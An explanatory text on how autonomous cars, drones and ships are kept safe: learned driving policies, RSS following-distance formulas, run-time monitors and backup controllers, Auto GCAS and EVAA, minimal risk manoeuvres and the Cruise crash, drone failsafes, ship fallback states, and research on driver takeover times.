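A policy is a function that maps each situation to an action. Engineers can train a neural network to act as a policy, either by imitating recorded human driving or by trial and error, usually in simulation. An end-to-end model takes in sensor data and outputs a path or control commands. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient, describes how driving research has moved from separate modules for perception, prediction and planning to end-to-end models, and increasingly to ones that also process language.

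Researchers call these vision-language-action models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write their general form as

a = H(F(x))

The input x can include camera images, lidar points, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F, a large vision-language model, combines these into an internal representation, and H, the action head, turns that representation into an action a. The action may be a series of points for the car to reach, a steering angle with throttle and brake values, or words for another program to interpret.

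The type of action head affects how the model fails. Some heads predict a single path. If half the drivers in the training data passed a parked van 2 metres to the left and half passed it 2 metres to the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may steer for the middle and hit the van. Other heads generate a path step by step from random noise, which lets them represent both options. A third type scores a set of candidate paths and selects the best. This keeps the car to paths it can physically follow, but the head cannot produce a path missing from the set.

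Hu and colleagues report that end-to-end models without language are largely black boxes and remain fragile in rare situations that their training data hardly cover. A model that imitates human drivers can also drift away from its training examples. If it steers slightly too far right, it reaches a position that the drivers were seldom in, so it has few examples to imitate and may make a larger error.

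Adding language gives the model general knowledge that may help with rare events, but it also makes the model slower. Some designs therefore use a large model to reason about the scene and give guidance, and a faster conventional planner to produce the path and enforce physical and safety limits. If the guidance is half a second old, a car at 20 m/s has travelled 10 metres since it was computed, so the planner has to be able to act without it.

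A learned policy may contain no explicit classification step. After the Tempe crash, investigators could list how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian at each moment and which path it had predicted for her. An end-to-end model might have no such record, because nothing in it has to correspond to "bicycle" or "crossing". Some models also output a list of objects, and many vision-language-action models produce a written explanation before they act. These outputs are useful evidence, but a network can output an explanation that it is slowing for a pedestrian when something else in the image determined its speed. Engineers can test for this by changing the explanation and seeing whether the action changes.

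### Checking the following distance

Checking an action can be much easier than explaining it. A short formula can test whether a car is too close to the one in front, whatever method set its speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include such a formula in their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, which expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; do not assume that others will give you the right of way; be careful where visibility is limited; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

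For the first rule, they consider the worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car is accelerating at that moment. It continues to accelerate for a response time ρ and then brakes more gently than the front car. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time, b is the minimum braking it will then apply, and B is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

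Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the distance is

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it is

d = 30 + 2.25 + 66.1 − 25 = 73.4 metres

The shorter distance is about what drivers leave when they follow the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front. At the longer distance, other drivers would often pull into the gap. Much of the distance comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², it would need only 12.8 metres at a response time of 0.5 seconds.

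When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may still accelerate during the response time, but must then brake at b or more until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the car in front does not brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that cars following this rule do not collide along the lane. It also translated the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

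The rules for cars in the same lane also avoid the conflict a ship can face when it must hold its course for one vessel and give way to another. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on the rear car's acceleration, and the rear car follows the lowest limit. If cars also had to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, that duty could conflict with the limits.

The proof depends on assumptions about other people's behaviour. Suppose the front car has excellent tyres and can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. The safe distance is then 45.4 metres, and in the worst case a car following at 40.4 metres would hit it at about 23 km/h. The rear car cannot measure how hard the front car can brake. A rule that assumed unlimited braking would solve this, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still and stay 65.4 metres behind.

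Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and reply that regulators should set the values, because these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may reasonably assume about others. The values could differ between robotic and human drivers, and between dry roads and ice. This is a good answer to the question of fault, which RSS assigns to whoever failed to respond properly. But people in the rear car can still be injured if the driver ahead brakes harder than the regulations assume. The formula also does not protect against a car that the sensors have missed.

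### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

The usual way to handle a failed check, called Simplex or run-time assurance, has four parts. A complex controller, which may be a learned policy, normally operates the vehicle. A simple backup controller can keep it safe but cannot do much else. A runtime monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety boundary, and a switch gives control to the backup if it is. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch thoroughly, but not the complex controller.

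Suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s towards the edge of the area where it may fly, and its backup controller can brake at 4 m/s². Stopping takes 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, in which the drone travels 1 metre, and the backup needs 0.3 seconds to take effect, which adds 3 metres. If the drone's estimated position could be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to switch to the backup no later than 18.5 metres from the edge. This distance doesn't depend on why the complex controller is heading that way, or whether it would have turned in time.

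This makes the arrangement attractive for learned software. Developers of aviation software normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that they cannot do this for a learned component, and proposes surrounding it with monitors instead. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), from the standards body ASTM, is meant to help applicants show aviation authorities that such an architecture keeps a drone's flight acceptably safe.

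Uber had turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking in its Tempe test car partly because the car had no switch to select between that system and the experimental software.

A monitor protects only against hazards for which someone has defined a boundary, and it needs reliable measurements. A monitor that used the same faulty lidar reading as the rest of the software would also have treated Amazon's two falling drones as if they were on the ground. The backup must also be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state. Braking to a hover works for a multirotor drone with enough battery, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving.

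### Taking control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the same structure, with a pilot in place of the complex controller. It has been in service since 2014 on the F-16, a crewed fighter jet, and was developed because many F-16 pilots had died by flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some were disoriented or distracted, and others had lost consciousness in a tight turn.

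The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, divides this path into a short delay, a roll to wings level with a 5-g pull (five times the force of gravity), and a straight climb. The software compares the path with a profile of the highest terrain ahead, from a stored digital map. According to the U.S. Air Force, the automatic recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches that profile. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear.

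Skoog lists the design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and many would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Waiting until the last moment to intervene also makes the decision easier. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up by then, so the software can act without working out whether the pilot is unconscious or taking a deliberate risk.

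The automatic recovery leaves a small margin for error. The test team measured this margin as "available reaction time", the number of seconds by which the recovery could have started later and still succeeded. A margin of 1.5 seconds is 150 metres of height for an aircraft descending at 100 m/s but only 30 metres at 20 m/s, so a fixed height for starting the recovery would be too cautious in some dives and too late in others. The team planned its first runs with a margin of at least 4 seconds and then worked down to 1.5. The U.S. Air Force counts 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were representative, the true failure rate per recovery is probably below about 0.2%.

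Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is older. One of the pilots saved was an Arizona Air National Guard student who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and regained consciousness as the jet was recovering from a dive. That save is hard to dispute, but a list of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot give a success rate. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

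### Ranking competing hazards

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent one hazard, collision with the ground. A drone without a pilot has to avoid the ground, other aircraft, obstacles and forbidden airspace, and avoiding one can lead it into another. NASA, working with the FAA and the US Department of Defense, developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) to deal with such conflicts.

EVAA has a separate monitor for each hazard. Mark Skoog, who led the project at NASA, explains in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor covering all hazards would become as hard to certify as the complex software it was supposed to check. Each monitor calculates how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control. A central function called the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor with the highest figure. The Moral Compass only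 compares these figures, which come from a separate set of "rules of behavior".

NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* ranks human safety first, preventing property damage second and completing the mission third. If a drone is about to hit a piloted aircraft and can avoid it only by diving into a hillside, EVAA may sacrifice the drone. Skoog stresses that the architecture does not dictate how much weight each priority gets. A regulator could set the weights, and a drone could load stricter rules about noise or privacy when it enters a city's airspace.

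Giving control to one monitor is simple and predictable, but the drone may miss a compromise. Suppose descending best avoids the other aircraft but leads into the hill, climbing clears the hill but leads towards the aircraft, and turning left avoids both more narrowly. If the aircraft monitor has control and accounts only for the other aircraft, it will order the descent and needlessly fly the drone into the hill. The method ACAS X uses for several intruders compares the worst result of each action, so it would choose the turn. It would also need a common scale for different kinds of harm, which Skoog's rules of behaviour could supply.

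An early version of EVAA settled conflicts between monitors in NASA flight tests. The pandemic prevented flight tests of the later version, but NASA reported that this version avoided mid-air collisions in simulators at a rate well above the standards being considered for small drones.

The FAA also sponsored an evaluation of EVAA's ground-collision software for light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues simulated more than 60,000 conditions for *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), and the software protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. They then ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, to see when it would have taken control. It would have taken control unnecessarily in over 30% of the flights, an average of at least once every 75 minutes or so.

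Most of the problems occurred near airports, where light aircraft approach the ground on purpose. The system is supposed to stay inactive around runways, but it would still have interrupted some emergency-landing practice and some touch-and-go landings, in which a pilot lands and takes off again without stopping. At least one false activation came from an error in the recorded altitude, so the rate in real flight might be somewhat lower. Hook and colleagues concluded that this version needed further tuning. A pilot would probably switch off a system that took control this often, losing its protection against collisions.

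## What the system does when it cannot continue

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds. A driverless taxi whose main computer fails on a motorway has no driver to take over, so its remaining working systems must end the trip and leave the car somewhere safe. The safe state differs between cars, drones and ships because they behave differently when their motors stop.

| Vehicle | If all power fails | Usual safe state | What that state requires |
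|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Rolls on until it stops or hits something | Parked out of traffic with the brake on | Brakes, steering and a free space |
| Multirotor drone | Falls | On the ground, away from people | Enough battery and a clear landing place |
| Ship | Drifts with the wind and current | At anchor, or holding position away from traffic | Shallow water and an anchor, or engines and positioning |

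A parked car stays where it is without a working computer. A multirotor cannot stay in the air indefinitely because hovering drains its battery, and if its motors stop at 60 metres, it hits the ground in about four seconds. A ship that loses its engine two nautical miles from a reef and drifts towards it at one knot reaches it in two hours.

### Where a car should stop

A car that cannot continue normally can stop in its lane, pull over, or drive on for a while with reduced ability. Stopping in the lane is the simplest for the system. Braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 7 seconds and 96 metres, but the car is then a stationary obstacle in fast traffic. To pull over, the system has to find a free space and steer into it despite the fault. Driving on to the next exit keeps the lane clear but relies on the faulty system for the longest time.

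The best choice depends on the road and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

A rough calculation shows why the answers differ. If a safe shoulder is 30 seconds' drive away and help will take 20 minutes to arrive, driving there is better unless a minute of driving with the fault is more than 40 times as dangerous as a minute standing in the lane. On a motorway, driving with a minor sensor fault is probably far below that threshold. On a quiet street, standing still is much less dangerous, so driving without being able to detect what is ahead could easily exceed it.

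*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets requirements for fully automated vehicles. The original text, since amended, requires a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, when the system reaches the edge of its design domain or a failure prevents it from driving. The system must also aim to stop and perform this manoeuvre after a crash, and passengers must be able to request one.

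During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in "the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre has to allow for the braking and steering that still work. A fault that does not significantly compromise performance requires only a safe response, which can include driving on at a lower maximum speed.

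Once stopped, the car may resume its trip only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Before then, an operator, on board or remote, can ask it to creep to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever ability remains. At that speed, 50 metres takes 30 seconds. Stopping early in a poor place is therefore less of a problem, provided that someone is available to make the request.

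The UN rules are less specific. They state when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how, or what the end state must be, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed official guidance. The expected end state in the guidance is a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly hazard lights. A proposed amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) specifies a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in the EU regulation.

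In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed adding to the guidance that every system leaving its design domain must aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not its fallback relies on a person. Another proposal four days later was to leave out an explanation of how fallback differs between systems that rely on a person and those that don't, because the experts had not fully explored the differences.

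The UN regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The taxi started braking only just before it hit her at about 30 km/h, and then stopped. A moment later it set off again and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

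Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, traced the second movement to a misclassification. After the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's software no longer tracked and classified her reliably. It detected the taxi's collision with her but classified it as a side impact instead of a frontal one. The software was programmed to pull over out of traffic after this kind of side impact, so the taxi pulled over with the woman underneath it.

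A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them as belonging to a person. The car finally stopped because the software interpreted a wheel's abnormal rotation as a mechanical fault.

Almost any other response would have been better than pulling over, but pulling over was reasonable for the crash the software had identified, because a car sideswiped by another vehicle should normally get out of the lane. The software chose this fallback using the same perception system that had just lost track of the woman. Fallbacks that depend on classifying a crash generally have this weakness, because the person or object a car has hit may be too close for its sensors to detect properly.

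A safer rule for city streets would be for the car to stay put after any unexplained impact until a person has checked around and under it. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known something had hit the car and would not have driven on without investigating. Where traffic moves at 30 km/h, the risk of another vehicle hitting the stationary car is usually small, but on a motorway it could be greater than the risk of moving.

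In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, changing it so that a car would stay stopped after some collisions where it would previously have pulled over. Cruise estimated that the old software could have caused a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a person at the wheel, so the company could easily have missed the problem.

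The EU regulation might not have prevented the dragging. After a crash, it forbids the system to resume "normal operation" until the car's self-checks or an operator confirm that this is safe. But pulling over can be part of the minimal risk manoeuvre that the regulation calls for, and it does not specify whether a car that has already stopped may move again to complete the manoeuvre. Self-checks might not have helped either, because the software had not classified anything under the car as a person.

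### Whether a stop in an unsafe place is a failure

The Cruise taxi did eventually come to a stable stop. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to report when a system needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal to revise the guidance on this item. SAE argued that the rules do not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an "unsafe stop location", a term they do not define, or when conflicts occur on the way there.

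On this reading, a car that stops on a level crossing has not failed, and neither has one that forces a cyclist off the road while pulling over. The Cruise crash would presumably still have to be reported because it injured someone, but a similar manoeuvre that narrowly missed a person might not.

One practical argument for the narrow reading is that software can easily log whether a car stopped, while the safety of the place depends on traffic, visibility and the time of day. If each manufacturer used its own definition of a safe place, the manufacturer with the strictest definition would report the most failures and look the least safe.

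Under the narrow reading, regulators would also have no failure reports about some of the worst stops, which are the ones they most need to learn from. This reading also fits poorly with the purpose of the condition, which is to reduce the risk of a crash. A car that stops on a railway line may well have increased its risk of a crash. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) had already called the term ambiguous because it covers both where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

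Regulators could avoid much of the difficulty by listing the places that count as unsafe, such as level crossings, tunnels and motorway lanes. Much of the necessary data should already exist, because the EU regulation requires the car to record the time and its GPS position when it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and when it reaches the final condition. An authority with access to those records could compare the positions with a map, without asking the manufacturer to judge its own stops. The authority would still have to decide what to do about a car that stopped in a motorway lane because it had no alternative. Reporting such a stop need not imply that the system chose badly.

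### When a drone should not fly home

Drone operators usually decide in advance what the drone will do in an emergency. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets them choose a response, called a failsafe, for each of several triggers.

| Trigger | Typical responses | How the response can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link to the pilot | Hold briefly, then return | Home may be out of reach |
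| Low battery | Warn, then return, then land as the charge falls | The drone may be over water or a crowd when it has to land |
| Lost positioning | Let the pilot fly manually, or descend | Wind can carry the drone sideways |
| Boundary breach | Hold, return or land | Holding can leave the drone outside the boundary |

A multirotor descending from 60 metres at 1.5 m/s takes 40 seconds to land. Without a position estimate it cannot correct for the wind, and an 8 m/s wind could carry it up to 320 metres sideways in that time.

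For most triggers, PX4 first holds position for a few seconds so that a pilot who still has a link can intervene. If several triggers occur together, it carries out the most severe of the chosen responses. The main responses, from least to most severe, are to warn, hold, return, land and terminate the flight, which can mean stopping the motors or releasing a parachute. If a response is impossible, PX4 moves on to one that still works. For example, a drone that loses both its link and its positioning cannot navigate home, so it descends where it is.

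A fixed order of responses makes the drone's behaviour predictable, and the operator can test it before the flight. But the order ranks responses by how drastic they are, not by how safe they are, so landing takes priority over returning even if the drone is above a lake and home is 200 metres away.

Returning home is a common response to a lost link, but it can be the wrong one. Suppose a drone loses its link 6 kilometres from home with 12 minutes of battery left. If it flies at an airspeed v against a headwind w, covering a distance d takes

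t = d / (v − w)

At 15 m/s in still air, the return takes 6,000 / 15 = 400 seconds, or 6.7 minutes, which leaves more than 5 minutes in reserve. Against an 8 m/s headwind, the drone covers 7 metres of ground per second and needs 857 seconds, or 14.3 minutes, so it would run out of power 960 metres from home.

The result depends heavily on the wind. At 6 m/s the drone gets home with 53 seconds to spare, and at 7 m/s it falls 240 metres short. An autopilot therefore needs a good estimate of the wind along the whole route. PX4 normally begins a return by climbing to a set height to clear obstacles, and the wind is usually stronger higher up.

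The same wind shortens the outward flight. With an 8 m/s tailwind, the drone travels at 23 m/s over the ground and reaches the 6-kilometre point in 4.3 minutes. An operator who expected the return to take about as long would underestimate it by 10 minutes. If the battery lasts 16.3 minutes in total, the drone has to turn back by 5.3 kilometres, or by 4.6 kilometres to keep two minutes in reserve.

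A battery threshold based only on percentage does not solve this problem. PX4's default "critical" level is 7%. If a full battery lasts 25 minutes, 7% gives 105 seconds of flight, enough for about 1.6 kilometres in still air but only 735 metres against this headwind. Newer versions can also compare the remaining flight time with the estimated time needed to return, and turn the drone back while it can still reach home. After that point, a return command may send the drone upwind until the battery is nearly empty and it has to land wherever it is.

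The better response is to choose another landing place while there is still plenty of power. In 12 minutes, this drone can fly 5 kilometres upwind, about 9 kilometres across the wind or more than 16 kilometres downwind. It can reach a prepared site 4 kilometres away across the wind in 5.3 minutes. The autopilot should compare flight times instead of distances, because the nearest site on the map may be upwind. If the operator has stored no alternative site, landing in an empty field straight away is probably safer than attempting the return.

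### Fallback states for ships

Under the ship Code, a ship's official record must list the conditions for entering each fallback state, the planned response, and the order of activation if there is one. According to IMO, the response covers entering the state, staying in it safely and recovering from it, and all of this should be testable. A plan only to stop the ship would therefore be incomplete, because it leaves out how the ship would stay safe afterwards.

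Anchoring is one possible fallback. Under the Code, software or remote operators should be able to drop the anchor in a fallback state. Anchoring works only in shallow enough water, because a ship typically needs anchor chain several times as long as the water is deep. With 300 metres of chain and a ratio of five to one, a ship can anchor in water up to 60 metres deep.

Holding position with engines and thrusters works in deep water, but it needs power, fuel and a reliable position estimate. It can also leave the ship in the way of other vessels. A ship that waits with working engines probably does not have the priority of a vessel unable to manoeuvre, so it may still have to move for approaching traffic.

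No single fallback therefore works everywhere, and IMO says that more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time if the risk assessment calls for it. Suppose holding position and anchoring each fail 1% of the times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. If half of each one's failures come from losing the same power supply, both fail at least once in 200 times. Designers can reduce this shared risk, for example by fitting an anchor that can drop without main power.

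A lost link is one of the most foreseeable reasons for a ship controlled from shore to enter a fallback state. If the loss follows a security incident, the ship should enter a suitable fallback state and be able to stay there until it has secure communications again, so its machinery has to support that state without instructions from shore. If the control centre itself is compromised, the ship should isolate its connection to the centre. It can then enter a fallback state or come under control from elsewhere, possibly from on board.

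The Code also tries to prevent unnecessary fallbacks. A fire in a compartment directly linked to the ship's control may force the ship into a fallback state, but a fire confined to any other compartment should not. A fallback has risks of its own. If a ship stopped in a busy strait because of a small fire in a storeroom, it could create a collision risk greater than the danger from the fire itself.

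If no fallback works, the contingency plan for the ship drifting towards a reef two hours away might be to call a tug. A tug that makes 12 knots has to start no more than 24 nautical miles away to arrive before the ship hits the reef, and closer still to have time to attach a line. The ship has no crew to handle the line, so the Code calls for towing gear that can be activated remotely or automatically where there is no other quick way to deploy it.

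A contingency plan, unlike a fallback response, can rely heavily on people improvising. IMO expects companies to prepare the plans in advance but adjust them to the emergency, using resources on the ship and ashore. The ship should alert its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, or when it needs to but cannot. When an emergency alarm sounds, designated people, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

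## Handing the decision back to a person on board

A vehicle that reaches its limits with someone aboard has an alternative to stopping, which is to issue a takeover request. The request helps only if the person has enough time to respond:

time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

A car at 130 km/h travels 36.1 metres every second, so it covers 361 metres while a driver takes 10 seconds to take over. If the sensors detect a stationary obstacle 250 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 6.9 seconds. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 81.5 metres, so the driver must start braking within 4.7 seconds to stop before the obstacle. With gentler braking at 4 m/s², the limit is 2.4 seconds.

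At this speed, the system therefore has to deal with sudden hazards itself. A handover works better for limits the car can foresee, such as the end of a mapped motorway section. If the map shows that end 2 kilometres ahead, the driver has 55 seconds to take over. Driving more slowly also helps. At 72 km/h, the car travels 200 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 50 metres to stop at 4 m/s², which just fits within a sensor range of 250 metres.

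### How long drivers take

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how quickly 26 drivers took control in a simulator when nothing was wrong. They travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) and either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The car would have travelled about 800 metres during the slowest takeover. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower on average, and their times varied more.

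Drivers who see no danger have no reason to hurry, so 25.7 seconds does not show how long they would need in an emergency. On the other hand, the requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so the drivers had little time to become absorbed in their newspapers. Someone who has been reading for an hour might respond more slowly.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The paper also compares pairs of conditions within the same experiments to estimate what makes drivers take over faster or slower.

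| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s (few studies) |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
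| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s (few studies) |

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so, and suggest that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position first. Practice matters when interpreting the average, because most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, whereas an owner may go months between requests to take over.

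Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In one experiment on non-urgent takeovers, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1 driver in 125 would need more than 10 seconds, and 1 in 1,000 would need nearly 14. The true tail may be longer, because the published averages leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time budget. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars.

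Researchers have now studied takeovers on real roads in Level 2 cars, whose drivers are already supposed to be watching. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to intervene before the system disengaged. These drivers were acting on what they saw, so there was often no takeover request from which to measure a response time.

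In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. This shows that danger can keep growing after a person takes control, even when that person was already paying attention. It does not show that taking over made these situations more dangerous, because the gap was already shrinking and nobody knows what the system would have done if left on.

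### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some record when the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands on the wheel. Others record the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

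Physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations, probably because it is partly a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer the second measure. But a startled driver can jerk the wheel by 3°, so steering past this threshold does not prove that the input was conscious, let alone well chosen.

Becoming aware of the surrounding traffic takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the other cars. Their accuracy on positions stopped improving somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20. The participants watched the scene from the start and had no car to control, so a driver who has to put down a phone first would presumably need more time.

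Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers' awareness is still low after that. They propose a time budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for stabilising the car and completing the manoeuvre. In ten studies that recommended a budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 312 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds, which is beyond a 250-metre sensor range. The studies used different criteria for success, so this total is only a rough guide.

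*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025), which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgency probably explains part of this, since drivers respond fastest when a crash is already close. Sekadakis and Yannis associate traffic with faster takeovers, while the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues associates it with slower ones. Both find that drivers take longer when they have more time.

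A car can also ask the driver to take over too early. Liang and colleagues report that performance improves as the time budget grows beyond what a driver needs, but worsens when it is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They recommend adapting the budget to the driver and the situation, which would require the car to predict, before issuing the request, how long the driver will take.

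### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft that still applies to cars and ships. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate, including the hardest and least predictable situations.

The person also loses the practice needed for those situations. Manual skill declines without use, and so does the ability to recall what to do under pressure. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated process usually used to run it manually and still have the skills to do so. The next generation may never acquire those skills. A driver who learns to drive in an automated car could take control for the first time in months on a wet road at night, just after the system has reached its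 limits.

Bainbridge also noted that plant operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to build up this awareness. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault until it no longer can. If one of a ship's engines gradually loses power, for example, an autopilot may apply more and more rudder to stay on course, and the officer may learn of the problem only when the rudder reaches its limit.

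Her remedies included regular manual practice and simulator training, but trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen. She also concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

Automation can reduce the total number of accidents even if it makes the driver worse at handling dangerous situations. Suppose a driver faces 100 such situations a year and fails in 1 out of 10,000. A system then handles 99 of them perfectly, and the driver, now out of practice, fails in 1 out of 200 of those that remain. The expected number of failures falls from 0.01 to 0.005 a year, even though the driver is 50 times more likely to fail in each one. If the driver instead failed in 1 out of 50, the expected number would be 0.02, double what it was without the system. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where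 the system hands over often enough for the person's failures to affect the total, but too rarely for the person to stay in practice.

### What a Level 3 car does about it

A Level 3 driver does not have to watch the road, so the car has to establish whether the driver could respond. According to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, the SAE and ISO standards call for sufficient warning but set no specific takeover time. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021, requires the car to check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If the car has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable.

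If the driver seems unavailable, the car gives a warning, then requests a takeover within 15 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 seconds after the request began. The car can start the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, the system may take up to 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, then 15 seconds for the warning, 10 for the request and 9 to stop at 4 m/s². The car travels more than 2 kilometres in those 64 seconds, and the system must handle everything on the way, so a Level 3 car needs much of the ability of a Level 4 car for about a minute.

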